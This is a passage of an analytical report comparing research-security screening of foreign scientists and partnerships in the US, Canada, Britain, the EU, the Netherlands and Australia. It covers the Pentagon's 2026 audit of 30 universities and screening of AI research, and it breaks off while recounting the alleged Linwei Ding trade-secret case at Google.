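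Managers accepted the recommendations but objected that paperwork failures did not show that American security was at risk. The objection is reasonable, since the inspectors checked whether forms were complete, not whether secrets had leaked. But 55% of the forms were incomplete, and an incomplete form is of little use for finding hidden ties. Another audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), recommended formal policies and more consistent work at the office that assesses research-security risks in the department's awards.

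### Should Chinese visitors be banned altogether?

Some senators think better vetting won't be enough. In June 2026 Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the energy secretary, citing the department's figures for Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year (Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026)). Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits and held about 1,300 longer research assignments, and the laboratories employed about 2,100. Chinese users accessed the user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators say China's National Intelligence Law applies to all of these people. In January they and nine colleagues had predicted that Chinese nationals would "turn everything they know over to the CCP", MeriTalk reported.

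These numbers are large, but they count access and do not show whether any harm resulted. A scientist who logs in to an X-ray source ten times may be counted ten times, and the totals do not separate green research from red. The law the senators cite is a reason for caution because of what it lets Beijing demand of its citizens, but it is not evidence of what these scientists have done.

Their GATE Act would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from every national laboratory unless the energy secretary decided that the benefits of admitting someone outweighed the risks. Democrats were blocking the bill in committee, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). A House draft, the *GATE Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed in July. Congress has meanwhile tightened the rules in smaller steps.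 The Washington Times (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 defence bill contained new limits on entry to sensitive Energy Department sites.

Unlike vetting, a ban by nationality would stop Lin even if nobody discovered what she did before. But it would also stop thousands of people who have nothing to hide, and a European with a secret contract at a Chinese military laboratory could still apply. The department objected that an earlier proposal of this kind would have "a significant impact" on the laboratories. More than 8,000 of their roughly 40,000 foreign users in the 2023 fiscal year came from China and Russia, according to AIP.

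A ban would make the most sense for red topics, where a mistake could do serious harm and relatively few visitors need access. It is much harder to justify at a user facility where most people intend to publish their work.

### After the visit

When Lin's stay ends, the laboratory has 15 days to record her departure in the department's database. It also needs to cancel her badge and her computer account. The account matters more because she could use it from China. Laboratories have sometimes been slow to cancel access. In an old audit that Lobsenz described in Defense Daily, 14 of 27 foreign nationals sampled at one laboratory still had site access they no longer needed. A follow-up in December 2019 found continuing problems in managing foreign visits, but no sign of unauthorised entry at the sites the auditors visited.

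A draft amendment to the 2026 defence act would have required universities to track certain former employees who had done Pentagon-funded work on export-controlled technology, and to report any who later joined a foreign organisation of concern. Congress left it out of the final act. The amendment would probably not have covered Lin anyway, because she stayed on her Chinese university's payroll. Her American hosts have no duty to find out whether she returns to the military laboratory a year later.

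## How do Canada, Britain, the European Union and Australia screen?

America's allies worry about the same harms but leave screening decisions to different people. Canada publishes two lists and asks researchers to apply them to their own projects. Britain leaves most decisions to universities and employs a small team to advise them. The European Union can only recommend measures to its member states. Australia's guidelines are voluntary, but a minister can cancel agreements.

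### Canada's two lists

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect on 1 May 2024. It bars a federal grant when a project aims to advance a listed technology and someone working on it has a current tie to a listed organisation, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023). The policy binds the three federal granting councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research facilities. A tie can be a job, an appointment, research carried out at the organisation, money from it, or in-kind support such as free software or laboratory time.

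Canada's technology list has eleven broad categories, including quantum science, artificial intelligence and advanced weapons. Outside the weapons category, the policy covers only the listed subcategories. The Named Research Organizations list included 103 universities, institutes and laboratories in 2024, according to the University of Waterloo. Canada describes the policy as "country-agnostic", but OpenSanctions' *Named Research Organizations JSON* lists only China, Iran and Russia as target countries.

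A project that only uses a listed technology is exempt. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who sorts data with artificial intelligence. The policy would apply only if the project began to improve the AI itself, and the researcher would then have to tell the funder. This partly answers JASON's objection to lists of sensitive fields, since the group studying bird migration would be exempt.

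Canada also ignores past ties. Keller's old visiting post would not matter there, although the Pentagon will count it until June 2028. Lin could disclose her three years at the military university and still join a Canadian project, provided her present employer was not on the list. Officials chose this rule for fairness, so that researchers could comply by giving up a post. That seems right for Keller, who can't undo a visit made in 2021. The rule is more generous to somebody who resigns the week before applying and means to go back. The policy treats a tie as over if the person has left and has no formal obligation to return, so an informal promise to return would not count as a current tie.

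The penalty for a current tie is fairly narrow. The application can proceed if the researcher ends the tie or leaves the project. Researchers who keep the tie can still apply for federal grants that don't advance a listed technology, and their colleagues can keep working with them on other work. Officials also say they did not design the list for deciding which students to admit.

Canada treats joint papers more carefully than the Pentagon's matrix does. Writing a paper with someone at a listed organisation does not give the Canadian author a tie to that organisation. But if a covered grant paid for the research, the paper counts as part of the funded work, and a co-author at a listed organisation could put the grant holder in breach. Canada makes an exception for team members who have since moved to a listed organisation, as long as they stopped work on the project before the move and are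 credited only for what they did earlier. That would help with the University of Rochester's worry about former students. Canada also exempts very large consortia that list hundreds of members as authors on every paper, if the members from listed organisations took no direct part in the funded work.

### How Canada checks the answers

Canada relies heavily on researchers' honesty. Applicants decide for themselves whether their project advances a listed technology. If it does, everyone with a named role signs a statement that they have no ties to a listed organization. Students, postdocs and staff without a named role must follow the same rule but don't have to sign the statement, and the grant holder must make sure they understand the rule. Visiting postdocs are often in this group.

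Twice a year, the funders check small random samples of grants they have already awarded. To reduce bias, they draw the samples by application number and use no personal information. The funder considers whether the applicant was right about the technology, with help from outside experts where necessary. Public Safety Canada, the security ministry, coordinates the check on the signed statements. That check starts with little more than a name, a main affiliation, and the project's title and abstract, so it will probably run into the same trouble with common Chinese names that NSF has.

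If a statement turns out to be false, the funder can stop the grant, demand the money back or bar the researcher from federal funding, permanently in the worst cases. Drawing the sample by application number is fairer than NSF's searches, because having worked with people in China doesn't make a researcher more likely to be checked. But a researcher with a hidden tie could easily finish the project before anyone checked. The funders can also check a particular grant if they receive information suggesting a breach.

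Canada reviews some research partnerships separately, under its National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships. The review began with Alliance, a programme that funds joint projects with private companies. Applicants who identified a risk had to carry out a mitigation plan throughout the research. In a progress report covering 2021 to 2023, the Government of Canada concluded that the guidelines had not unduly affected the programme's success rate. This is useful evidence of how the guidelines affected applicants, but it doesn't show whether the plans reduced the risks.

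Officials refer the more worrying partnerships to Public Safety Canada, which typically checks them before the funder decides. Both policies now use the same list of sensitive technologies, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*. A university's project with a company can therefore have its risks properly assessed in advance, whereas applicants for an ordinary grant in the same field usually just answer a yes-or-no question about ties.

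Canada's policy does not treat work on a listed technology as a concern on its own, and it describes such work with like-minded partners as "strongly encouraged". British witnesses have made the system sound stricter. Peter Mathieson, the principal of the University of Edinburgh, told MPs in April 2026 that Canadians could work on listed technologies only with specific permission, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

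### Britain's advice team

British universities make most screening decisions themselves. After MI5's alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, the MP Alicia Kearns asked whether the government would reform ATAS, its clearance scheme for foreign researchers. The minister replied that the government had no current plans to do so in response to the alert, and that universities "remain responsible for due diligence" on their international collaborations (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026).

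Since 2021 the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has required grant holders to carry out appropriate due diligence on collaborations as a condition of funding, and it added two more conditions in April 2024, according to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*. The name comes from Trusted Research, a guidance campaign that the part of MI5 that advises on protective security launched in 2019. Under the guidance, academics should find out who their partners are and how somebody might misuse the work.

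For harder cases, universities can turn to the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which the government created in 2021. It has 19 staff, including 13 advisers in five cities. Between March 2022 and March 2026 it dealt with more than 155 institutions and managed over 500 cases, most of which the universities raised, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). That is only about 125 cases a year nationwide. The most common subject was export control, and the research was often on advanced materials, AI or quantum technology.

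RCAT's surveys found that institutions had become more confident about research security between 2023 and 2025, and that more of them had formal policies. The surveys relied on self-assessment, so they can't show whether institutions had also become better at spotting risky partners.

The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) advises British universities, but they make the final decision. The government has binding powers only over certain activities. It clears many foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), licenses exports of controlled technology, and can intervene in investments under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A joint project that involves none of these can go ahead even if RCAT has doubts, though few universities would want to have to justify ignoring a warning.

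Mathieson, the universities' lead on international security, told MPs that every other country had "RCAT envy". His role made him hardly a neutral judge, but he also called the team under-resourced and said the demands on it were excessive.

### What the MPs found

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *China and the UK economy* on 2 November 2026. The committee recommends better funding for research security, to stop sensitive technology and data reaching China. It also thinks the present system "lacks agility and speed", which leads cautious universities to give up "potentially valuable" collaborations (Times Higher Education, *UK response to research security threats 'lacks agility and speed'*, 2026). More broadly, the MPs accused ministers of "making up" their China policy as they went (Grandjean, *UK Government is 'making up China policy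 as it goes'*, 2026).

The clearest example of delay came from Ben Moore, who spoke for universities at a hearing in June. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records his account of a university project that was sponsored by some large British companies and depended on two Chinese doctoral students. The government took more than six months to say whether the university could recruit them, and the partner withdrew. Moore said the two were apparently the only people in the world who could do the work, which is hard to believe. This is only one case, and officials decide nearly all ATAS applications on time. But the late ones probably include many of the most specialised projects, which are the hardest to assess and perhaps to replace.

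Moore said the files wait because the government has too few scientists who can judge complicated cases. If so, hiring more RCAT advisers would help universities prepare their questions but would not get them answers much faster. Moore added that universities did not mind a refusal if it came quickly and was based on evidence.

Sam Dunning, who runs the research group UK-China Transparency, was more worried about work that nobody reviews. Dunning had brought a list of recent papers with military or dual-use applications, some on coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. A formal partnership with a contract and payment goes through the university and perhaps RCAT, but two friends who decide to write a paper together may tell no one.

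Moore agreed that this was a "massive risk" and said universities were responding with mandatory training. The list shows that checking contracts misses a lot of collaboration, though it doesn't prove that any of the authors broke a rule. Dunning also told MPs that the worst arrangements, such as multimillion-pound programmes with the Chinese military, had stopped.

According to Moore, the training lacks convincing examples. Senior academics who have brought in millions of pounds ask for real cases of something going wrong, and universities could offer only anonymised or hypothetical American ones. Universities had been asking the government for some time to declassify British cases. MI5's alert, issued nearly four months after the hearing, gave them a named British case.

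Moore also wanted to copy Canada's dedicated funding for research security, at a cost of about £100 million over three or four years. Canada offers this money to institutions that receive at least $2 million in eligible research funding, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne, Minister Holland and Minister LeBlanc*. Moore said the funding had been "transformative", and that Canadian universities had gone from one person working on the problem to teams with Mandarin speakers who could trace the ownership of a partner's parent company. Christopher Smith of UKRI was less keen; he thought universities had an absolute obligation to do this work anyway, and warned that more regulation could make decisions even slower.

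Universities also have a financial conflict of interest that a government adviser doesn't, which is a reason to hesitate before leaving so much to them. About 9,000 or 10,000 of Edinburgh's students come from China, and Mathieson told MPs that a sudden loss of international students would wreck the finances of most British universities. The MP Charlie Maynard suggested that this gives universities an incentive to be nice. However, a university can turn down a partner in Harbin without turning away fee-paying students, and nobody at the hearing cited a case where fees had swayed a decision.

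### Britain's missing strategy

The government has promised a Research Security Strategy that will set out "a single, coordinated Government view" for the first time. In November 2025 a minister said only that it would be published when it was complete (Parallel Parliament, *Research*, 2025). It was still forthcoming ten months later, according to Jones's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026), which also reports academics' complaints about the existing measures.

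The government has since abolished the science department, which had run RCAT, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, has stood down, according to Research Plus' *Statement on HM Government Changes*. RCAT now belongs to an enlarged business department. The government would normally reply to the committee's report within two months, by early January 2027.

In 2024 a previous British government planned to consult on security clearance for key university staff, money for universities' own security work, and a larger role for RCAT, according to the UK government's *Government to launch new consultation to protect UK universities from security threats*. Clearance would have moved Britain towards vetting its own academics as well as foreign arrivals.

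The UK government has separately announced a £3 million package to deal with pressure on researchers. It includes a route for university leaders to report interference directly to officials, including the security services. In April 2024 three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University and demanded that it stop a research project, according to *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Checks on partners or visitors would not have prevented that. Mathieson supported more help but pointed out that universities would now have two services, each meant to be their single point of contact. For example, someone whose Chinese sponsor demands unpublished data could reasonably contact either.

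### The European Union's recommendation

The European Union has no common system for screening visiting scientists. On 23 May 2024 its member governments adopted a non-binding Council Recommendation on enhancing research security, which asks them and their research institutions to assess and manage risks in international cooperation. Who makes the decision and what a refusal means therefore vary by country, and often by university.

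The recommendation grew out of the union's economic security strategy of June 2023, according to *Research Security*, a page from Austria's innovation ministry (BMIMI). Member states have since made research security one of eight actions in their shared research agenda for 2025 to 2027, and Austria has included it in its national plan.

In February 2026 the European Commission published its first report on what countries had done, the *European Research Security Monitor*. It describes an approach based on "strengthened self-governance" by researchers and their institutions, with information and advice from public authorities. The report includes practical examples from across the union because people in the field had asked for them. They can help a university that is starting from nothing, but a qualitative report can't show how many institutions check their partners or how often they refuse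 one.

The European Union may adopt binding rules later. It is discussing a European Research Area Act that would include provisions on research security and academic freedom, according to *Research security for an open academic system* by SwissCore, the Swiss research office in Brussels.

### The Dutch plan to vet individuals

The Netherlands began in 2022 by opening a national contact point, very like Britain's RCAT, where universities could ask for advice.

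In 2025 the Dutch government proposed a law that would require researchers and master's students to get clearance before working with designated sensitive knowledge. Officials expected thousands of checks a year. The state would decide each case, and universities would be unable to overrule a refusal. Dutch universities warned that slow checks would drive good candidates to other countries.

The Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and specialised courses to carry out United Nations sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the state had not adequately justified treating people differently by nationality. A new law can let officials examine an applicant's career and sponsors, but it would be vulnerable to the same challenge if they refused everyone from a particular country.

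### Australia's guidelines and veto

Australia's government and universities wrote their guidelines together through the University Foreign Interference Taskforce, set up in 2019. The 2021 version asks universities to investigate partners in proportion to the risk, and to have staff who may be targets of interference declare their foreign affiliations and financial interests. Each university decides how to act on this information, and may use ASPI's tracker to help.

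Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020 requires public universities to notify the foreign minister of agreements with foreign governments, and with foreign universities that lack "institutional autonomy", for example because most members of the governing body must belong to the ruling party. The minister can forbid such an agreement, or cancel one already in force, if it would harm Australia's foreign relations or conflict with its foreign policy.

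This power applies only to agreements, so the minister could use it to end a joint laboratory with a Chinese university but would need a different law to keep out one of its chemists. Nor does it cover scientists who write a paper together without an agreement. The test concerns diplomacy, so a deal could fail it without threatening security. The minister first used the power in April 2021 to cancel four agreements made by the state of Victoria, two of them with China under the Belt and Road Initiative. No university was a party to any of the four.

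### Lists, advice or vetting?

Canada's lists make its screening the most predictable. A researcher can look up an organisation before writing the proposal, and the later check uses the list as it stood on the day of the application. At the Pentagon, by contrast, a partner can become a problem while the proposal is under review. Canadian researchers may still have to guess whether a project advances a technology or only uses it, but they can ask for advice. Moore told MPs that most questions about AI or quantum technology in Britain are answered case by case, with no red lines that a university could consult first.

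Lists are also the easiest method to get around. The institute in MI5's alert hid its link to Chinese intelligence, and officials can't list an organisation they don't yet know about. Canada therefore tells researchers to keep investigating partners that aren't listed. A good adviser can follow a suspicious funding trail, but usually only if a university notices something odd and asks. Vetting individuals has the best chance of catching Lin, provided that she appears in intelligence records. If she doesn't, her clearance may make her hosts less careful.

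Canada avoids most delay by checking after it has paid the grant. That seems sensible for research that will soon be published, where a mistake loses some grant money and perhaps a little know-how. It would protect a missile-guidance laboratory poorly, because nobody can take back what a visitor has already learned. For a few projects like that, it is worth waiting to check each person properly.

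Discrimination law favours rules based on conduct and institutions rather than nationality. Canada's guidance calls it "discriminatory and unacceptable" to exclude people from a project because of their ethnicity or country of origin, and adds that doing so does not improve security. Its list still affects Chinese researchers far more than French ones, but a Canadian-born professor with a post at a listed university faces the same bar, and anyone can remove it by resigning, which would not be possible if the bar were based on nationality. A vetting system could avoid singling anyone out by checking everyone who enters a sensitive laboratory, including citizens. That would produce thousands more files, and according to Moore, Britain already has too few scientists to review its existing ones.

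## How do universities check their own foreign ties?

American universities have less say than British ones over which partners are acceptable, because their funders set so many of the rules. But the universities still do much of the checking. A funder learns about a researcher's ties mainly when it receives a proposal or report, whereas the university employs the researcher all year, signs the contracts and invites the visitors.

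### Inside a research-security office

At many universities, researchers disclose their outside ties every year, not only when they apply for a grant. They list their past and planned travel, gifts, funding, possible conflicts of interest, and collaborators and their affiliations, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025).

In the past, a university could comply with the law just by collecting information about its researchers' foreign ties. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who now works for the risk-assessment company IPTalons, told Physics Today that nobody checked whether the information was true, though that is changing. Using the company's own data, Shannon estimates that 95% of researchers with US funding have some international connection and that 75–80% of them have left something unreported. Shannon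 attributes most of the omissions to paperwork errors and considers 3–5% deliberate. IPTalons benefits if universities worry about omissions, but the estimate is also a good reason not to read much into any one of them. If the estimate is right, a university that investigated every omission would be investigating roughly three-quarters of its federally funded scientists.

Tam Dao, who used to investigate economic espionage for the FBI, runs research security at Rice University in Texas. Dao says disclosures often raise flags. When one does, Dao's office explains the funder's rules, and the researcher may have to choose between accepting mitigation and giving up the funding. Mitigation can mean extra training, ending a collaboration, refusing foreign money or free travel, or meeting the funder's counterintelligence staff. This advice would help Keller, the invented physicist whose joint papers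 the Pentagon and NIH would treat differently.

Somebody then has to check that the researcher keeps to the conditions. A department head could review the researcher's new papers and travel requests once or twice a year. That would catch a joint article with a laboratory the researcher had promised to stop working with, but not weekly video calls with its staff.

Universities have stepped up their reviews of foreign partnerships, contracts and gifts, and tightened their rules on conflicts of interest and commitment, according to the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). The association wrote this summary to persuade Congress not to add duplicate rules. It is good evidence that universities have taken these steps, but not of how well the steps work. They probably work best on formal agreements, because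 a joint laboratory or a sponsored project needs the university's signature and an informal joint paper doesn't.

Travel reviews can also lead researchers to avoid payments they would have to explain. A physics professor originally from China told Physics Today about being invited to speak at a university in Shanghai during a private trip in 2023. The professor paid for the local travel and lodging to avoid having to explain Chinese money to the university and funders. The rule changed the paperwork, but the audience heard the same talk it would have heard if the hosts had paid.

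### What Washington requires

NSPM-33, a 2021 presidential memorandum, requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research-security programmes. About 400 universities exceed that amount, according to Physics Today. White House guidance from July 2024 requires these institutions to certify that they provide training in cybersecurity, research security and export control. They must also train covered individuals who travel abroad and set up a system for reporting trips.

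The guidance gave funding agencies six months to submit their plans and up to six more to put new policies into effect. Universities could then have up to 18 months to comply, which put the latest possible deadline around January 2027. But according to the AAU, the agencies had still not introduced the certification in February 2026, and universities were waiting for final guidelines on cybersecurity and travel. Universities that had already built their programmes had done so without knowing the details of the requirement.

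The training is further along because Congress required it separately in the CHIPS and Science Act. It applies to the people on a grant, regardless of how much total funding their university receives. The Energy Department began enforcing it in May 2025, followed by NSF and the Agriculture Department that December, NIH in May 2026 and NASA in August. All five accept the same short course from the SECURE Center, an NSF-funded body based at the University of Washington that advises universities on research security.

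### Reporting foreign money

Universities also report money from abroad, under two laws with different thresholds. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires them to report gifts and contracts from any foreign country worth $250,000 or more a year to the Education Department. NSF requires universities it funds to report direct or indirect support of $50,000 or more each year, but only from sources associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

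A $100,000 contract with a company in Shenzhen would therefore normally appear only in the NSF report. A $300,000 gift from a German foundation would appear only in the Education Department's report, and a $300,000 contract with the company in Shenzhen would appear in both.

The Education Department publishes figures on universities' foreign funding on a dashboard. Universities reported more than $5.2 billion for 2025 and $67.6 billion since 1986, according to a weekly federal update from George Washington University. In February 2026 the department added the sources of the money, including organisations the government considers a concern. But the dashboard gave only cumulative totals and could not sort them by date, so a reader who found a Chinese defence company listed beside a university could not tell whether the money was still coming or had stopped years earlier.

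In August 2026 a House committee reported that Harvard had received more than $630 million from Chinese sources, according to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties*. A total like this can sound more alarming than it should, because it doesn't show how much of the money paid for research or whether the research was sensitive.

The reports are most useful for finding large contracts that deserve a closer look. A research-security office could also compare them with professors' disclosures and ask why a professor who runs a project for a Chinese sponsor did not mention it. But the reports' usefulness depends on universities reporting fully. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that American universities with joint institutes in China had improved their disclosures, but that "serious gaps still remain".

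Even a complete and accurate report would miss many of the ties that worry security officials, because universities report only the money they receive. It would not show a talent-programme salary paid straight to a professor's Chinese bank account, an unpaid honorary post or a joint paper. It would also omit Lin, the hypothetical battery chemist, because her Chinese university pays her directly and her American host receives nothing.

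### Two weeks to audit everything

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties. The universities had to audit their academic, financial and research collaborations with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with "organizations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes". They also had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, and adopt mitigation plans that included ending "problematic partnerships". The deadline was 31 August, and the Pentagon made future federal research funding depend on compliance.

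Confucius Institutes were language and culture centres that the Chinese government supported on American campuses from 2004. Congress later barred universities that host one from receiving Pentagon money. Military Times reported that almost all had closed by 2023, when a government watchdog found that some universities still received support from the institutes' former Chinese partners. The Pentagon did not explain in its announcement how to recognise a "rebranded" institute, so it is unclear whether an ordinary Mandarin programme with a Chinese partner would count.

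The rest of the order relied on the list of 130 institutions that the Pentagon had published on 23 July. Some universities on it, such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, had been listed for less than four weeks. The order also went beyond Section 215, which bans the use of Pentagon money for joint research with listed institutions. Universities had to report a student exchange with a listed partner even if it used no Pentagon money and so would not break that ban.

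The Pentagon did not publish the names of the 30 institutions, but a US official gave them to DefenseScoop for its article *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. They include Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins, as well as Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Tahlequah, Oklahoma. Neither the official nor the Pentagon explained the choice. Physics World noted that the Trump administration had already criticised prominent universities on other grounds and was fighting Harvard in court, which might help explain why Harvard is on the list but does little to explain why Drake is.

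Two weeks is very little time for a large university to find all its foreign ties, which may be scattered across dozens of departments. Five days before the deadline, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published a checklist in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026). It covers gifts and contracts, professors' outside posts, joint projects, technology licences, visiting researchers, and foreign access to equipment, data and computers. The firm also advised universities to work out which law gave the Pentagon the authority to ask.

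Braverman and colleagues warned against automatically ending foreign relationships and recommended sorting ties by risk and recording the reasons for keeping the safer ones. The advice is sensible, though it comes from a firm that sells help with such audits. It is also hard to follow in a hurry, because a university can cancel a student exchange with one letter, but to defend it must find out who took part, what they studied and what they had access to. In its *Department of War communication*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced a coordinated review by several campus offices and also defended "transparent and secure international collaborations".

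### More than 80 terminations

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships they had identified with listed institutions. It counted more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), a news summary of the announcement. These included "precautionary" terminations involving organisations not on the list. The Pentagon also praised seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, for acting quickly.

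Four days later, in a video, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described the 80 terminated programmes as "new propaganda cells" of the Confucius Institutes that had "popped up" to steal intellectual property and influence students. This doesn't fit the Pentagon's own announcement, in which some of the 80 were programmes with listed research institutions.

Two days before Hegseth's video, the Washington Post published a useful check on the Pentagon's claims, based on 17 of the universities' response letters. *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) reports that the Post found many of the universities had already planned to end the programmes or said that the partnerships did not involve sensitive technology. Six of the 17 planned to keep at least some of their ties to Chinese institutions.

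The letters also have weaknesses as evidence. The 17 universities may not be typical of the 30, and a university that fears for its funding has a strong incentive to describe its partnerships as harmless or nearly over. But a plan to close a programme is fairly easy to check against earlier contracts and emails, and a university would take a big risk by inventing one in a letter to the Pentagon.

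The Pentagon could still be right even though the six universities kept ties, since "mitigated" need not mean "ended". A university might continue a joint degree in history, for example, but bar its partner's staff from engineering laboratories. The ties might also be with Chinese institutions that are not on the list. The Pentagon said it would keep assessing universities that retain "problematic relationships".

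The Pentagon recorded 80 steps towards ending ties, just under three per university, but this count does not measure how much risk those steps removed. In an invented case, a university has a student exchange with Fudan that expires in December, an agreement with another listed university that nobody has used since 2019, and an active research project on heat-resistant alloys with an unlisted institute in Harbin. The university lets the exchange lapse, cancels the unused agreement and keeps the alloys project. It can report two terminations, even though the tie most likely to help a military continues.

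The count also overstates the order's effect because it includes terminations that would have happened anyway. Universities had been leaving Chinese partnerships for some time. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already listed Berkeley's joint institute with Tsinghua University and Illinois's with Zhejiang University among those that had ended, and Berkeley and Illinois both later received the audit order. The order may well have hurried some universities along, but measuring its effect would require knowing how many of the 80 ties would still exist without it.

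To judge the audit, outsiders would also need to know how many ties the universities started with and how often they found that sensitive research had been exposed. The order required the universities to assess that exposure, so the Pentagon should have at least some of the answers. It could publish them without naming any professors. Jason Day, a Pentagon official, had told a workshop that there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research-security policies, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025).

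### Who thought the audit was fair?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, justified the order by saying universities that take taxpayers' money must meet the highest standards of research security. After the audit, he said the Pentagon had gone "30-for-30" in working with universities to end relationships with "malign foreign entities". John Moolenaar of the House China committee had backed the order the day after the Pentagon announced it. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he said universities that repeatedly ignore problematic relationships "should face real consequences".

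There is a reasonable case for such an order. A university's central office may not know what its departments have agreed to, and few universities would search every department in August unless a funder made them. The threat to funding was also serious. According to Physics World, losing Pentagon money could force whole research groups or departments to close.

The American Council on Education, which represents university leaders, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, told the Associated Press that the council had helped the government develop the first version of the list during Trump's first term. She said most of its members then moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). She worried that the government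 would hold universities liable for partnerships that predate the list.

Spreitzer is right that being told to conduct an audit is not evidence of misconduct, and the Pentagon made the suspicion worse by refusing to say how it chose the 30. Her point about members moving away from listed institutions is less reassuring, because it cannot apply to those the Pentagon added to the list in July.

The Chinese embassy in Washington said it opposed the politicisation of "normal scientific, educational, and academic exchanges", and called on the United States to "abandon the Cold War mentality". The objection is fair for a language programme or an undergraduate exchange, but much weaker for joint work with a laboratory that develops missile parts. The Pentagon has not said how many of its 80 terminations involved each kind of exchange.

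## How is screening applied to AI research and AI companies?

A university reviewing a foreign partnership asks who the partner is and how somebody could use the joint work. The second question often doesn't help much in artificial intelligence (AI). For example, software that tracks moving objects in video can follow cyclists or tanks, and its inventors have usually published the method.

AI researchers' unpublished work can be worth more than their papers. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory publishes a paper on flying drones through smoke. An engineer in Harbin could learn the method from the paper. A visiting student with a login could also copy the weights, read the notes on two years of failed training runs, and use the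 university's processors for another project. Screeners therefore have to consider what a visitor could access, as well as whether the research is open.

### What the "sensitive" label changes

Canada's list of sensitive technologies and the US Energy Department's risk matrix both include AI. NSF planned to extend TRUST, its case-by-case review, to AI.

Whether a project's topic affects screening depends on the funder. A computer scientist in Toronto with an honorary post at a listed Chinese university must give it up to win a federal grant for building a better speech-recognition model, but not for a project that only uses one. The Pentagon's matrix would apply to an American's post at a listed university in the same way whether the project developed AI, used it, or studied concrete.

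### Joint papers with two Chinese laboratories

The risk-research company Strategy Risks published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* in December 2025 in partnership with the Human Rights Foundation, a New York charity. The report examines Western work with two state-backed Chinese AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The two laboratories have co-written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). Their co-authors include researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Oxford. The papers repeatedly acknowledge Western public funders, including, according to the Foundation, NSF, NIH, UKRI, the European Union's Horizon programme and two Pentagon research agencies.

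The count shows that these collaborations are common, but it covers all overseas co-authors, not only those at famous Western universities. The acknowledgements are weaker evidence, since a paper may acknowledge NSF only because one American author had an NSF grant.

The foundation's main objection also differs from the Pentagon's. It describes the laboratories as "embedded in the country's surveillance apparatus" and fears that Western researchers are helping China watch and repress its own people. That is a serious reason to refuse a partner, but most research-security rules aim to protect the host country. Better technology for recognising faces in a crowd, for example, could greatly help the Chinese police without strengthening the Chinese army.

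A joint paper is weak evidence of military benefit, since the Chinese army can read it whether or not a Westerner helped to write it. The collaboration gives the army something more only if the Chinese authors gained skills, code or data they lacked, and the Western authors may have learned just as much from them. The topic and the partner matter more than the number of papers. The papers on drone swarms that Sam Dunning showed British MPs are more worrying than a typical paper in the 3,000, because their subject has an obvious military use and their Chinese authors work at defence institutions. An investigator would need further evidence to show that an army benefited, such as a weapons contract or a later military paper that builds on the work.

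### Linwei Ding at Google

Companies do their screening as employers. An engineer who does not work on a federal grant does not have to submit a Biographical Sketch or certify anything about talent programmes, so the company has to rely on its contracts and its own monitoring. Google already had both when Linwei Ding began copying its files.

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. Ding's contract ruled out any other work that conflicted with Google's business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) makes the following allegations. In May 2022 Ding started uploading confidential files to a personal account, first pasting the contents into a note-taking application and saving them as PDFs, which helped to avoid immediate detection. Less than a month later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company,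 emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent that winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded and was running a company called Zhisuan, and Google did not know about either role.

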